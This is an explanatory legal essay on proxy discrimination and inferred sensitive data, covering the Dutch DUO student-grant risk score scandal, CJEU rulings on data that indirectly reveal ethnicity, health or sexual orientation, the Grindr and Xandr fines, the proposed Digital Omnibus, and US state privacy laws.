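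The 2019 figures show a similar pattern. By then most new students could no longer get the grant, and the 50,230 students who had it were mainly in vocational education. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to be classified as high risk (a ratio of 0.9), because DUO often did not know where their parents lived. But they were 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a visit.

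Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the manual disparity arose. The written instructions are a likely explanation, because they also contained proxies. Residents of Dutch student houses usually choose their new housemates, and PwC cites research that students without a migration background are heavily overrepresented there. A rule that exempted student houses from checks therefore benefited mostly these students. Replacing the score with human judgement would not have removed such rules, which were harder to detect than the score because nobody could reproduce the employees' choices.

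A defender of DUO could point out that in 2014 DUO judged 60% of the visited students with a non-European background to be misusing the grant, compared with 17% of the others. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mainly to excessive checking. More checks explain the larger number of cases, but not why a higher share of the visited students in that group were judged to be misusing the grant.

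The rate may reflect more misuse, or how inspectors and employees judged the evidence. PwC found minutes from 2013 that mention "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports, and DUO had no guidelines for weighing the facts of a case. But objections succeeded equally often for students of every origin. The only independent check, two random samples, was too small to show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

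### DUO's justification

In 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had developed the model with municipalities and social security investigators, using characteristics of students who received the grant. According to PwC, officials and investigators chose risk factors from experience at a workshop, and DUO kept those for which it had data. Investigators then visited about 80 addresses in a pilot, and the designers considered whether the results made sense. PwC found no risk analysis behind the criteria and no formal validation by any expert.

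As early as February 2010, a document noted that the selection consisted mainly of vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. The designers did not investigate further or change the model.

Once the checks were running, DUO judged them largely by their financial results and the share of visited students who lost the grant. That share cannot validate the criteria. Suppose 10% of students misuse the grant in each of two groups of equal size, and DUO visits 900 students from one and 100 from the other. It will find 90 cases in the first group and 10 in the second. An official who looks only at those 100 cases will wrongly conclude that students in the first group misuse the grant more often.

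Random samples avoid this error, and DUO had taken them in 2014 and 2017 to estimate the extent of misuse. PwC used them to test the score and found that it flagged 26% of the students who were misusing the grant and 24% of those who were not. This is hardly better than random selection, although the samples contained few cases of misuse. *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, Algorithm Audit's first report on the checks, nevertheless called the profile effective. The government later conceded to the Tweede Kamer that type of education had too weak a statistical link with misuse to be a justified criterion. Type of education was also one of the two inputs that put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage.

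### From an unjustified proxy to a breach of the GDPR

On 11 November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its finding that DUO had violated the GDPR, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports. According to Computable, the authority concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory, and therefore unlawful, because the criteria had no objective justification. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that the authority also criticised DUO for never evaluating the algorithm.

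A named student's course, age and address are personal data, and calculating a score from them is processing, so the GDPR applies even though the file doesn't contain the student's ethnicity. Under discrimination law, an organisation can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group only by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but DUO could not show that its criteria were suited to it.

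The next step in the argument is Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires all processing of personal data to be lawful and fair. Processing that breaks the ban on discrimination is unlawful, even if the agency has a statutory task that would otherwise allow it to use the data. It is also hard to call such processing fair to the people it disadvantages.

Under this reasoning, DUO's use of the proxies in its score could be unlawful even if they are only ordinary personal data. Whether a vocational course or a short distance "reveals" ethnic origin determines only whether the stricter rules of Article 9 also apply.

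The authority had used similar reasoning before, when it fined the Dutch tax administration €2.75 million for processing the dual nationality of people who applied for childcare allowance. It called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. "Improper" corresponds to the word for "unfair" in the Dutch text of the GDPR. Nationality is not on the Article 9 list either.

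Zuiderveen Borgesius had named discrimination law and data protection law as the two main legal tools against discriminatory algorithms. The DUO case combined them, so a privacy regulator with investigative powers could act on indirect discrimination. The regulator did not have to prove intent, which the new US credit rule requires of anyone challenging a lender's proxy. But this route does require proof that a group was disadvantaged. DUO's own data could not provide that proof, and the score was in use for eleven years before anyone produced it.

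### Whether a validated criterion would have passed

Distance from the parents' home is the criterion with the strongest justification. A student registered nearby can easily go on sleeping there, which is a reason to expect more misuse. If a large random sample had confirmed this among students of every origin, distance would not have been a proxy in the Federal Reserve's narrow sense, and DUO could have argued that it was an appropriate criterion.

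DUO would still have had to show that the criterion was necessary. It originally aimed for 4,000 visits a year. If random visits found misuse in 5% of cases and visits based on distance in 10%, the criterion would raise the number of cases found from 200 to 400. The other 3,600 visits would go to students who had done nothing wrong, and a disproportionate number of those students would have a migration background. A court would have to weigh the 200 additional cases against that burden, and ask whether a less harmful method could achieve much the same. PwC suggests better communication as one possibility, since it had substantially reduced the misuse of a rule on repaying student debt.

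A validated distance criterion might therefore have been justified, particularly if it had greatly improved detection, but by the government's own account the education criterion would not have been. Validating the score would also not have made the whole process justifiable, because most of the disparity arose when employees chose from the list. In *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International also objects that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. That objection to scoring vocational students higher would apply even if education were uncorrelated with origin.

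### Apology and compensation

On 1 March 2024, PwC's neighbourhood figures led the education minister and the head of DUO to apologise for indirect discrimination. When the data on origin arrived in May, the minister wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

On 29 October 2024 the district court of Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had led to the visit, and that DUO could not use it. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), reports the ruling. In November the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from the risk-based checks since 2012, under a €61 million plan, according to Holstege and colleagues.

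DUO began making repayments in September 2025. On 2 April 2026 the minister accepted that the state was also liable for damages, because the decisions had violated both the ban on discrimination and the GDPR, and the home visits had violated the right to privacy. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026) sets out the offers:

- €500 for about 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty
- €2,000 plus interest for about 10,000 people who had to repay money or pay a fine, with the option of an individual assessment instead

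Up to 4,000 people who were visited during pilots between 2009 and 2012 can also apply, but DUO has no accurate list of them. The ministry expects the damages scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who really were living with their parents, since the evidence against them was unlawful too. DUO is handling the claims itself, although some former students doubted that it would be impartial.

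The ministry and DUO were still working on a new system of checks in April 2026. For now, DUO chooses students for home visits at random, without using individual profiles. Random selection probably finds fewer cases per visit, but it spreads the burden evenly and, if DUO makes enough visits, will produce the data DUO lacked when it designed the score.

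## EU court rulings on data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly

The Dutch regulator could act against DUO without deciding whether its proxies "revealed" ethnic origin, but only because there was proof of discrimination. If a proxy counts as special category data, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits an organisation from using it without an exception such as explicit consent, even if no group ends up worse off. Whether a proxy counts as such data depends on how the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets Article 9, since national courts must follow its interpretation.

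Article 9 applies only to personal data, so a court has to establish that a proxy relates to an identifiable person before considering how sensitive the proxy is.

### When a proxy is personal data

In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU broadly interpreted the definition of personal data that is now in Article 4(1) of the GDPR. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted a copy of his marked script. The Court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The phrase "any information" in the definition includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. An examiner's comment is linked to the candidate in all three ways, because it describes the candidate's performance, is meant to assess it and can affect their career.

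On the same reasoning, a bank's estimate that a customer is 77% likely to be Black is that customer's personal data, although it is only a guess. The status of a postcode and the statistics that go with it depends on what somebody has combined them with:

| Data | Personal data? |
|---|---|
| A table showing that 60% of people in a postcode belong to an ethnic minority | No, because it describes an area |
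| A customer's name and postcode | Yes |
| A note in the customer's file giving a 60% chance of belonging to the minority | Yes, even if the customer does not belong to it |
| The same file with a code in place of the name | It depends on who holds it |

The table of shares would relate to identifiable people only if the area were tiny. If only one family lives there, for example, a statistic about the area is also about that family. Otherwise, anyone may publish or buy the table, and the GDPR applies only when they look up a particular person in it.

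This leaves a gap in data protection law. Suppose a retailer studies the table and decides not to offer same-day delivery in three postcodes. The retailer uses no personal data to draw its delivery map, and processes personal data only when a customer enters an address and the website checks it against the map. Data protection law therefore applies only to the map's use on individuals, although discrimination law can apply to the map itself.

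From 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm with social and demographic criteria to estimate which political party people were likely to favour. One man, offended that the company had linked him to a particular party, sued for compensation. The CJEU's 2023 ruling dealt only with the compensation and assumed that the guess was his personal data.

A person can ask for a copy of such an estimate, but when they can have it corrected is less clear. In *Nowak* the Court explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. A company could argue similarly that "77% likely to be Black" accurately records the output of a formula, even if the customer is white. That argument is weaker once the company treats the customer as Black.

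### Data held without names

The last row of the table concerns a dispute that followed the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. The SRB invited their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

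A lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision, and in September 2025 the CJEU reversed that judgment. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the CJEU held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, so the EDPS did not have to analyse each comment. It also held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

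*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) describes the Court's approach as relative because the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. Suppose a shop sends an analytics firm a list of purchases with codes instead of names, and the firm calculates how likely each customer is to be pregnant. The scores are personal data for the shop, which can match them to names. If the firm has no reasonable means of identifying the customers, it may not be handling personal data, and therefore not special category data either, however reliable the scores are.

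The more a record reveals about a person, the easier it usually is to identify them from it. Many customers buy unscented lotion, but perhaps only one bought a particular set of 25 products on particular dates, and anyone who knows about a few of those purchases could find that customer's record and see the rest. A company will therefore find it hardest to show that it cannot identify anyone when it holds long lists of weak proxies.

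### The Lithuanian declaration of interests

The leading case on indirect inference is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), better known as *OT* after the initials it uses for the director of a publicly funded environmental organisation. Lithuanian law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse, cohabitee or partner, gifts worth more than €150 and transactions worth more than €3,000. Lithuania's ethics commission published most of this on its website. In February 2018 the commission found that OT had broken the law by refusing to submit a declaration, and he went to court.

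The Lithuanian law barred the commission from publishing "special personal data", which included data on ethnic origin, health and sex life. The form therefore left out sexual orientation, but it included the partner's name, which could act as a proxy. If a man's declaration named another man as his partner, any visitor to the website could infer his sexual orientation. The regional court in Vilnius asked the CJEU whether publishing the name amounted to processing special category data.

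The wording of Article 9 offered an argument against covering some data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. The article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had observed that "reveal" is consistent with indirect deduction, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. Read literally, Article 9 could therefore cover a name that hints at someone's religion but would not cover one that hints at their sexual orientation.

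The Court rejected this distinction between "concerning" and "revealing" for two main reasons. First, the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, so it does not consistently use the two words to mean different things. Second, the regulation aims at a high level of protection, especially where processing could seriously interfere with private life, and the Court concluded that excluding data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly would make that protection less effective. A partner's name was not inherently sensitive, but it became special category data because someone could infer sexual orientation from it by "comparison or deduction".

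The ruling seems to cover nearly every published record that names somebody's partner, because even a declaration that names a man's wife points to a sexual orientation. The court also accepted a chain of two proxies, since a reader infers sex from the partner's first name and then orientation from the sex of both partners. The inference about orientation is uncertain, because a man married to a woman may be bisexual.

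The Court also ruled that publishing the names was disproportionate. It suggested that the website could refer to "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" without a name and still list that person's business interests. Unlike most proxies, the name could easily be removed while keeping most of the information needed to detect a conflict of interest.

### Accuracy, intention and certainty

*OT* left open whether an organisation has to be interested in the sensitive fact, and whether it matters if the inference is wrong. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) answered both questions. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had forbidden Facebook's owner to combine users' accounts with records of their visits to other websites and apps unless the users consented. Some of those sites were for gay dating, political parties or health problems.

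In a case involving Meta, the CJEU ruled that visiting a website related to a sensitive topic, such as a political party's site, can reveal special category data even if the user doesn't register or order anything. The ban in Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Meta therefore could not defend itself by saying it only wanted to sell adverts. A journalist who reads a party's website for work has the same protection as a supporter. This makes sense because an incorrect inference about someone can harm them as much as a correct one.

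The Court left it to the German judges to determine whether the data allowed anyone to learn such facts. It also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary items together and cannot separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. This could make an entire browsing history special category data, even though the proxies are spread over hundreds of visits.

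The issue in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) was how certain an inference about a person's health must be for the data to count as health data. A German pharmacy sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competing pharmacist sued because the customers had not explicitly consented to the use of health data. The data were each customer's name, delivery address and details of the medicine.

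The Advocate General in that case, Maciej Szpunar, thought these were not health data. People also buy such medicines for relatives or to keep at home, so an order supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the buyer's health. In his view, Article 9 required some minimum degree of certainty.

The Court disagreed, because an order links a named person to a medicine and to the conditions it treats. The medicine only had to be intended for the customer "with a certain degree of probability", and the Court added that an order might also reveal the health of somebody else, such as a relative at the delivery address. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in March 2025 and decided against the pharmacy.

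### How probable the inference must be

The Court has never said how probable an inference must be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. Suppose 70% of people who order hay fever tablets take them themselves. If that makes an order health data, then a surname and address that make someone 77% likely to be Black would seem to be data revealing ethnic origin.

Statistical proxies may be distinguishable from the data in *OT*, *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke*. In those cases, anyone could draw the inference from the ordinary meaning of the record, such as sexual orientation from a partner's name or hay fever from an order for hay fever tablets. A postcode is linked to ethnic origin only through statistics about other people. But the Court's phrase "comparison or deduction" is broad enough to include looking up a postcode in a census table, and the Court's concern for effective protection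 applies to both kinds of inference.

A numerical threshold would create problems of its own. In the earlier example of a town where 20% of people belong to a group, a feature three times as common inside the group raised the probability to 43%, and three such features together raised it to 87%. Courts could choose between at least three rules:

- If any improvement on the base rate is enough, each feature is special category data. So are most first names, postcodes and shopping lists.
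- If membership has to be more likely than not, no single feature qualifies but any two together do, because they raise the probability to 69%. A company's duties would then change when it added a second column to its database.
- If the inference has to be nearly certain, even all three features together fall outside Article 9, and so do the pharmacy orders that the Court has already included.

The middle rule also gives small groups little protection. If 1% of people have an illness, and they are 50 times as likely as others to buy a certain product, a buyer has a 34% chance of having the illness. An insurer could do a great deal of harm with a list of these buyers, even though most of them do not have the illness.

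The Court has treated proxies for ethnicity differently in two discrimination cases. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters out of reach, six or seven metres up, only in a mostly Roma district. The Court accepted that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could complain about it. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth alone does not justify presuming that somebody belongs to a particular ethnic group. A company could cite this case to argue that a postcode reveals even less about ethnicity. The counterargument is that *Jyske Finans* concerned the reason for treating someone differently, while Article 9 is meant to prevent the exposure of sensitive facts.

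### Whether the mere possibility of inference is enough

A shop needs addresses to deliver parcels. If Article 9 applied whenever someone could infer ethnic origin from an address, the shop would need explicit consent or another exception for every delivery to a mostly minority neighbourhood. To identify those neighbourhoods, it would also have to collect data on ethnicity, which the rule is meant to protect.

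Regulators have tried to avoid this result by looking at context. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidelines on social media targeting in 2021. Under these guidelines, a single record of a visit to a place that people of a certain religion typically go to is generally not special category data by itself, but it can become so if a company combines it with other data or uses it to classify people by religion. Similarly, photographs often indicate ethnic origin, but under the GDPR's preamble, processing them does not always count as processing special category data. However, the preamble discusses this only in relation to biometric identification.

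The guidelines were written before *OT* and *Meta*, and *Meta* made the company's aim irrelevant, so a test based only on purpose no longer works, at least where the data actually reveal the sensitive fact. A test based on what the holder could realistically infer with its other data and tools would fit the rulings better. It would also resemble the approach in *EDPS v SRB*, where the same file had a different status for different holders. Under such a test, a courier's address list would usually be ordinary data, but the same list might not be if the company holding it also had census tables and a surname model. The CJEU has not adopted this test, which would leave companies unsure of their position as inference gets easier.

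A broad reading also makes it harder to detect discrimination against the people it protects, because an organisation needs an estimate of people's ethnicity to check whether its decisions disadvantage an ethnic group. The EU's AI Act contains a limited exception for such checks. Some scholars would go further and abolish the separate list of sensitive categories.

### Automated decisions based on proxies

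Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under paragraph 4, even these decisions may not be "based on" special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of that data or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases.

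Whether this restriction covers proxies is unsettled. If a postcode reveals ethnic origin in the sense of *OT*, a lender that automatically rejects people partly because of their postcode has based its decision on special category data, and would need each applicant's explicit consent or a specific law. The lender could argue that it based the decision on the risk of default in the area and never estimated anyone's ethnicity. *Meta* weakens that argument because Article 9 can apply even if a company did not intend to obtain the sensitive fact. But *Meta* concerned the processing of data, and a court could require a closer connection before it called a decision "based on" ethnic origin.

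The CJEU also widened Article 22 in a 2023 case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have made a decision.

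Article 22 would probably not have helped the Dutch students. The score influenced whom DUO chose to visit but did not determine it, and most of the disparity arose in the manual selection, which Article 22 does not restrict.

### Grindr and Xandr

The clearest enforcement against the use of a behavioural proxy comes from Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, and about five advertising companies that received its users' data. The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined Grindr NOK 65 million in 2021 for sharing the data without valid consent. Norway's Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine in 2023, as did the Oslo District Court in 2024.

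Grindr disputed that using the app revealed a particular sexual orientation. Datatilsynet replied that using it strongly indicated that a person belonged to a sexual minority, and that this was enough for Article 9 to apply. A rough calculation supports the regulator. Suppose 5% of men are gay or bisexual, and 20% of them use the app, compared with 0.1% of other men. Of 10,000 men, about 100 gay or bisexual men and 10 others would be users, so about 91% of users would be gay or bisexual. *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* later supported this position, because Article 9 still covers data when the inference is uncertain or occasionally wrong.

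On 2 October 2026 Datatilsynet fined one of the advertising companies, Xandr, which Microsoft has owned since 2022. Xandr ran platforms for apps selling advertising space and for advertisers buying it through real-time bidding, the automatic auctions held while a page or app loads. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Xandr processed at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, together with their IP address and advertising ID, a code that identifies a phone to advertisers. Datatilsynet classified these as personal data and as data concerning sexual orientation, regardless of whether Xandr had labelled anybody as gay.

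The fine was NOK 92 million, or about €8.5 million. *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (Chen, 2026) calls it a record, which is true only for Norway, and reports that Xandr had three weeks to appeal. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 54-page decision in more detail. Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for getting consent. Datatilsynet found that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, so it had to check for itself that the consent was valid. It also found that Xandr had deleted records while it knew it was under investigation.

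The decision makes every company in the chain responsible for the proxies it receives. But this kind of protection is slow. The decision came nearly seven years after the complaint and concerned data from July 2018 to April 2020. Datatilsynet calculated the fine from Xandr's revenue instead of Microsoft's, which capped it at €20 million.

Use of Grindr is an exceptionally strong proxy for sexual orientation, which people can infer from it without statistics. The case therefore does not show how far Article 9 extends to weak proxies such as postcodes.

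### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU rules on data, privacy and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is meant to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. A draft leaked in early November 2025 would have reversed much of the case law on inference by limiting the special protection for most Article 9 categories to data that directly reveal the characteristic of a specific person. A partner's name or an order for hay fever tablets would then have been ordinary personal data.

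Such a rule would be easier for companies to apply, and it would solve the problem of the courier's address list. But Article 9 would not cover a company that inferred who was pregnant or gay entirely from purchases and app use. Several groups in the European Parliament attacked the leaked draft in the week before the official proposal, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* reported. The Commission dropped this change from the version it published on 19 November 2025.

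The Digital Omnibus proposal would change the definition of personal data. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that information would not be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. Supporters could present this as writing *EDPS v SRB* into the law. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, and the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow" the concept of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

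For proxies, this change could matter almost as much as the one the Commission dropped. Article 9 covers only personal data, so a company whose data fell outside that definition would also escape the rules on sensitive data. An advertising company such as Xandr might argue that its data are not personal because it knows a phone's advertising ID and that the owner uses Grindr, but cannot learn the owner's name. That argument might fail, since the GDPR's preamble already treats singling someone out as a way of identifying them. But noyb, the privacy group that backed the complaint against Xandr, claims in *Ranking* that the original proposal would have removed even online advertising from the GDPR, though this is a campaigner's reading of the text.

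The Commission also proposed to relax Article 9 for AI developers whose training data contain some sensitive information despite efforts to avoid it. Developers want this partly because of *Meta*. If one sensitive item brings a whole data set under Article 9 when the items cannot be separated, a large collection of web pages is certain to be covered. The European digital rights network EDRi (2025) objected to the whole package, arguing that there was no clear evidence that it would make the law easier to follow.

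The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. White reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. They would allow some use of sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, with new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that companies could rely on a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without consent, although people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

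The European Parliament, which has an equal say, has not yet agreed on a position. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft from Parliament's negotiators would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the Commission's changes. The negotiators presented a first draft on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). By October, members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. In noyb's analysis, many of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy, including by limiting the scope of the rules, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly wanted to strengthen the rules. The definition of personal data could therefore change again, even though the member states want to keep it.

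Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament, the member states and the Commission can begin negotiating only after that. Until they adopt a new text, the current Article 9 and the CJEU's broad reading of it continue to apply.

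## US and British privacy rules on inferred sensitive data

In the EU, information can be special category data because somebody could deduce a sensitive fact from it, as the CJEU held in *OT*. Most US and British rules treat a list of purchases or a surname as ordinary data until a company uses it to infer something sensitive. A shop therefore does not have to handle every receipt as sensitive data, but customers' protection depends on what the company does with their data internally, which outsiders can rarely see.

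### Washington's definition of health data

The US federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and other health care organisations, but not most shops and apps. Washington State filled part of that gap in April 2023 with the *Washington My Health My Data Act*. The Act protects "consumer health data", meaning personal information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health status. The definition lists 13 kinds of data, the last of which is information that a business derives from nonhealth data and "processes to associate or identify a consumer" with any of the other twelve. The Act gives "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data" as examples and mentions machine learning as one way of producing them.

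The Act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive". A business may collect health data only with the consumer's prior consent, or to the extent necessary to provide something the consumer has requested. These limits apply to inferring health data from other data, even if the business obtained all of that other data lawfully.

The Act does not cover government agencies, so a fraud score like DUO's would fall outside it. It also covers only health data, so a shop could infer a customer's race or religion from the same purchases without needing consent under the Act.

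### When a shopping record becomes protected

Take a retailer with a pregnancy score like the one Target reportedly built. A customer buys unscented lotion, zinc tablets and a large bag of cotton wool. The state's guidance for businesses, the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), discusses such a score and treats it as protected health data. Read together with the Act, it gives this sequence:

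| What the retailer does | Is it handling consumer health data? |
|---|---|
| Records the three purchases | No |
| Uses the record for refunds and restocking | No |
| Calculates that the customer is probably pregnant | Yes, and it needs consent before the calculation |
| Shares the score with another company | Yes, and it needs a separate consent |
| Sells the score | Yes, and it needs the customer's signed authorisation |

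The protection begins when the retailer processes the purchases to link the customer to a pregnancy. Since the retailer cannot know beforehand who is pregnant, it has to ask everyone it intends to score. The request must state the purpose, so the retailer would have to tell its customers that it wants to predict pregnancies from their shopping, and many would presumably refuse.

The same reasoning applies to medicines. The Act lists the purchase of prescribed medication as health data, but under the guidance a purchase of non-prescription medicine counts only if the business draws an inference from it. An online order for hay fever tablets is therefore not normally health data in Washington, although it is in Germany after *Lindenapotheke*.

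It is less clear whether the purchase records themselves become health data once the retailer has scored them. The Act refers to information "derived or extrapolated" from nonhealth data, which describes the score better than the records. But the attorney general's guidance exempts nonhealth data only if the business does not process them to identify a health status, which suggests that the records lose their exemption when it does. This matters if the customer uses her right to have her health data deleted. If only the score is health data, the retailer can keep the records it would need to recalculate the score, although it would need her consent to recalculate it.

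The guidance is not binding, and lawyers disagree about how much it settles. The privacy law firm Hintze Law complains in *Washington My Health My Data Act* that the guidance does little to limit the Act's potentially sweeping scope, because under it toiletry purchases are only "ordinarily" not health data. The law firm Miller Nash goes further in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), writing that purchase histories for supplements are now routinely treated as protected. It cites no case, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the guidance unless the seller draws an inference from the purchases.

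A retailer could also try to avoid the definition by never predicting pregnancy. Suppose its software learns that people who buy lotion, zinc and cotton wool often buy nappies six months later, and starts showing them adverts for prams. The customer sees the same adverts as before, but no file contains a pregnancy score. The retailer would argue that it processed her purchases to predict a sale, not to associate her with a health status. The wording allows that reading, but it also allows a court to treat predicting nappy purchases six months ahead as predicting a birth.

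### Lawsuits under the Act

A violation of the Act is automatically a violation of Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. Usercentrics' *Understanding the Washington My Health My Data Act (MHMDA)*, a guide from a company that sells consent software, puts the maximum civil penalty at $7,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs have to prove an injury to their business or property, which is a serious obstacle for the customer in the example, because a retailer that guesses she is pregnant has intruded on her privacy without obviously costing her money.

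A Washington resident filed the first private lawsuit under the state's My Health My Data Act on 10 February 2025, suing Amazon over advertising code it supplies to app developers (Orrick, *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act*, 2025). According to the complaint, more than 10,000 apps contained the code, which sent Amazon location data that could show, for example, a user's visit to a cancer clinic. Amazon denied the allegations. News From The States quoted a spokesperson as saying that Amazon's contracts prohibit app publishers from sending it health data, and that it discards any it receives by accident. The plaintiffs dropped their claims in May 2025, and the case closed in June without a ruling on the merits, according to Usercentrics.

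A stronger test came in November 2025, when a customer sued the companies behind Uncle Ike's, a Seattle cannabis retailer, in federal court (Law360, *K.R. v. 1400 23rd LLC et al*, 2025). The complaint alleges that tracking tools on the shop's website sent Google information about customers' purchases and their appointments for medical marijuana cards. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* adds that the shop allegedly configured the tools to report the specific products people put in their carts. Castic and Slater, in *Washington Marijuana Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act*, think the court's view of harm could set a pattern for later cases. The plaintiffs claim an invasion of medical privacy and a loss in the value of their information. If the court accepts that loss of value as an injury to property, the customer with the pregnancy score could make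 the same claim.

Neither lawsuit depends on the Act's wording about proxies. The Act lists precise location separately and protects it if it "could reasonably indicate" an attempt to get health services, whatever the company does with it. It also separately lists data that identify someone seeking health care, such as a booking for a medical marijuana card. The Act therefore protects a location because of what it could reveal, as EU law does, but whether it protects a shopping list depends on what the business does with the list.

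The second trigger is easier to avoid when two companies split the work. If a retailer sends an ordinary purchase list to an independent advertising firm and the firm calculates the pregnancy scores, the retailer can argue that it shared no health data. The firm would then need consent from people it has never dealt with.

As of November 2026 no court had interpreted the Act's key terms, according to Usercentrics. In October Washington's Supreme Court decided that the state's older privacy act does not stop a children's hospital from using Meta's tracking tool on its public website, as reported in Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*. Claims over website tracking may therefore rely more on the newer Act. Washington still has no general privacy law. In August 2026 its attorney general recommended stronger protection for sensitive data and limits on using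 data for unrelated purposes, according to WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026). A limit on unrelated uses would apply to the retailer's pram adverts whether or not the retailer had calculated a score.

### California, Colorado and the UK

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people ask a business for the personal information it has collected about them. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that this right covers the business's own inferences if it draws them from the kinds of information listed in the Act and uses them to create a profile of the consumer. It doesn't matter whether the underlying facts came from the customer, a data broker or public records. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit ZIP code only to deliver a parcel, for example, has not created a profile.

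The pregnancy score meets both conditions, so a Californian customer can demand to see it. The retailer can withhold the formula as a trade secret, but not the score. It does not need her consent to calculate the score. The CCPA also treats information a business analyses about a consumer's health as sensitive, so she can limit how the retailer uses the score, but only if she finds out about it and objects.

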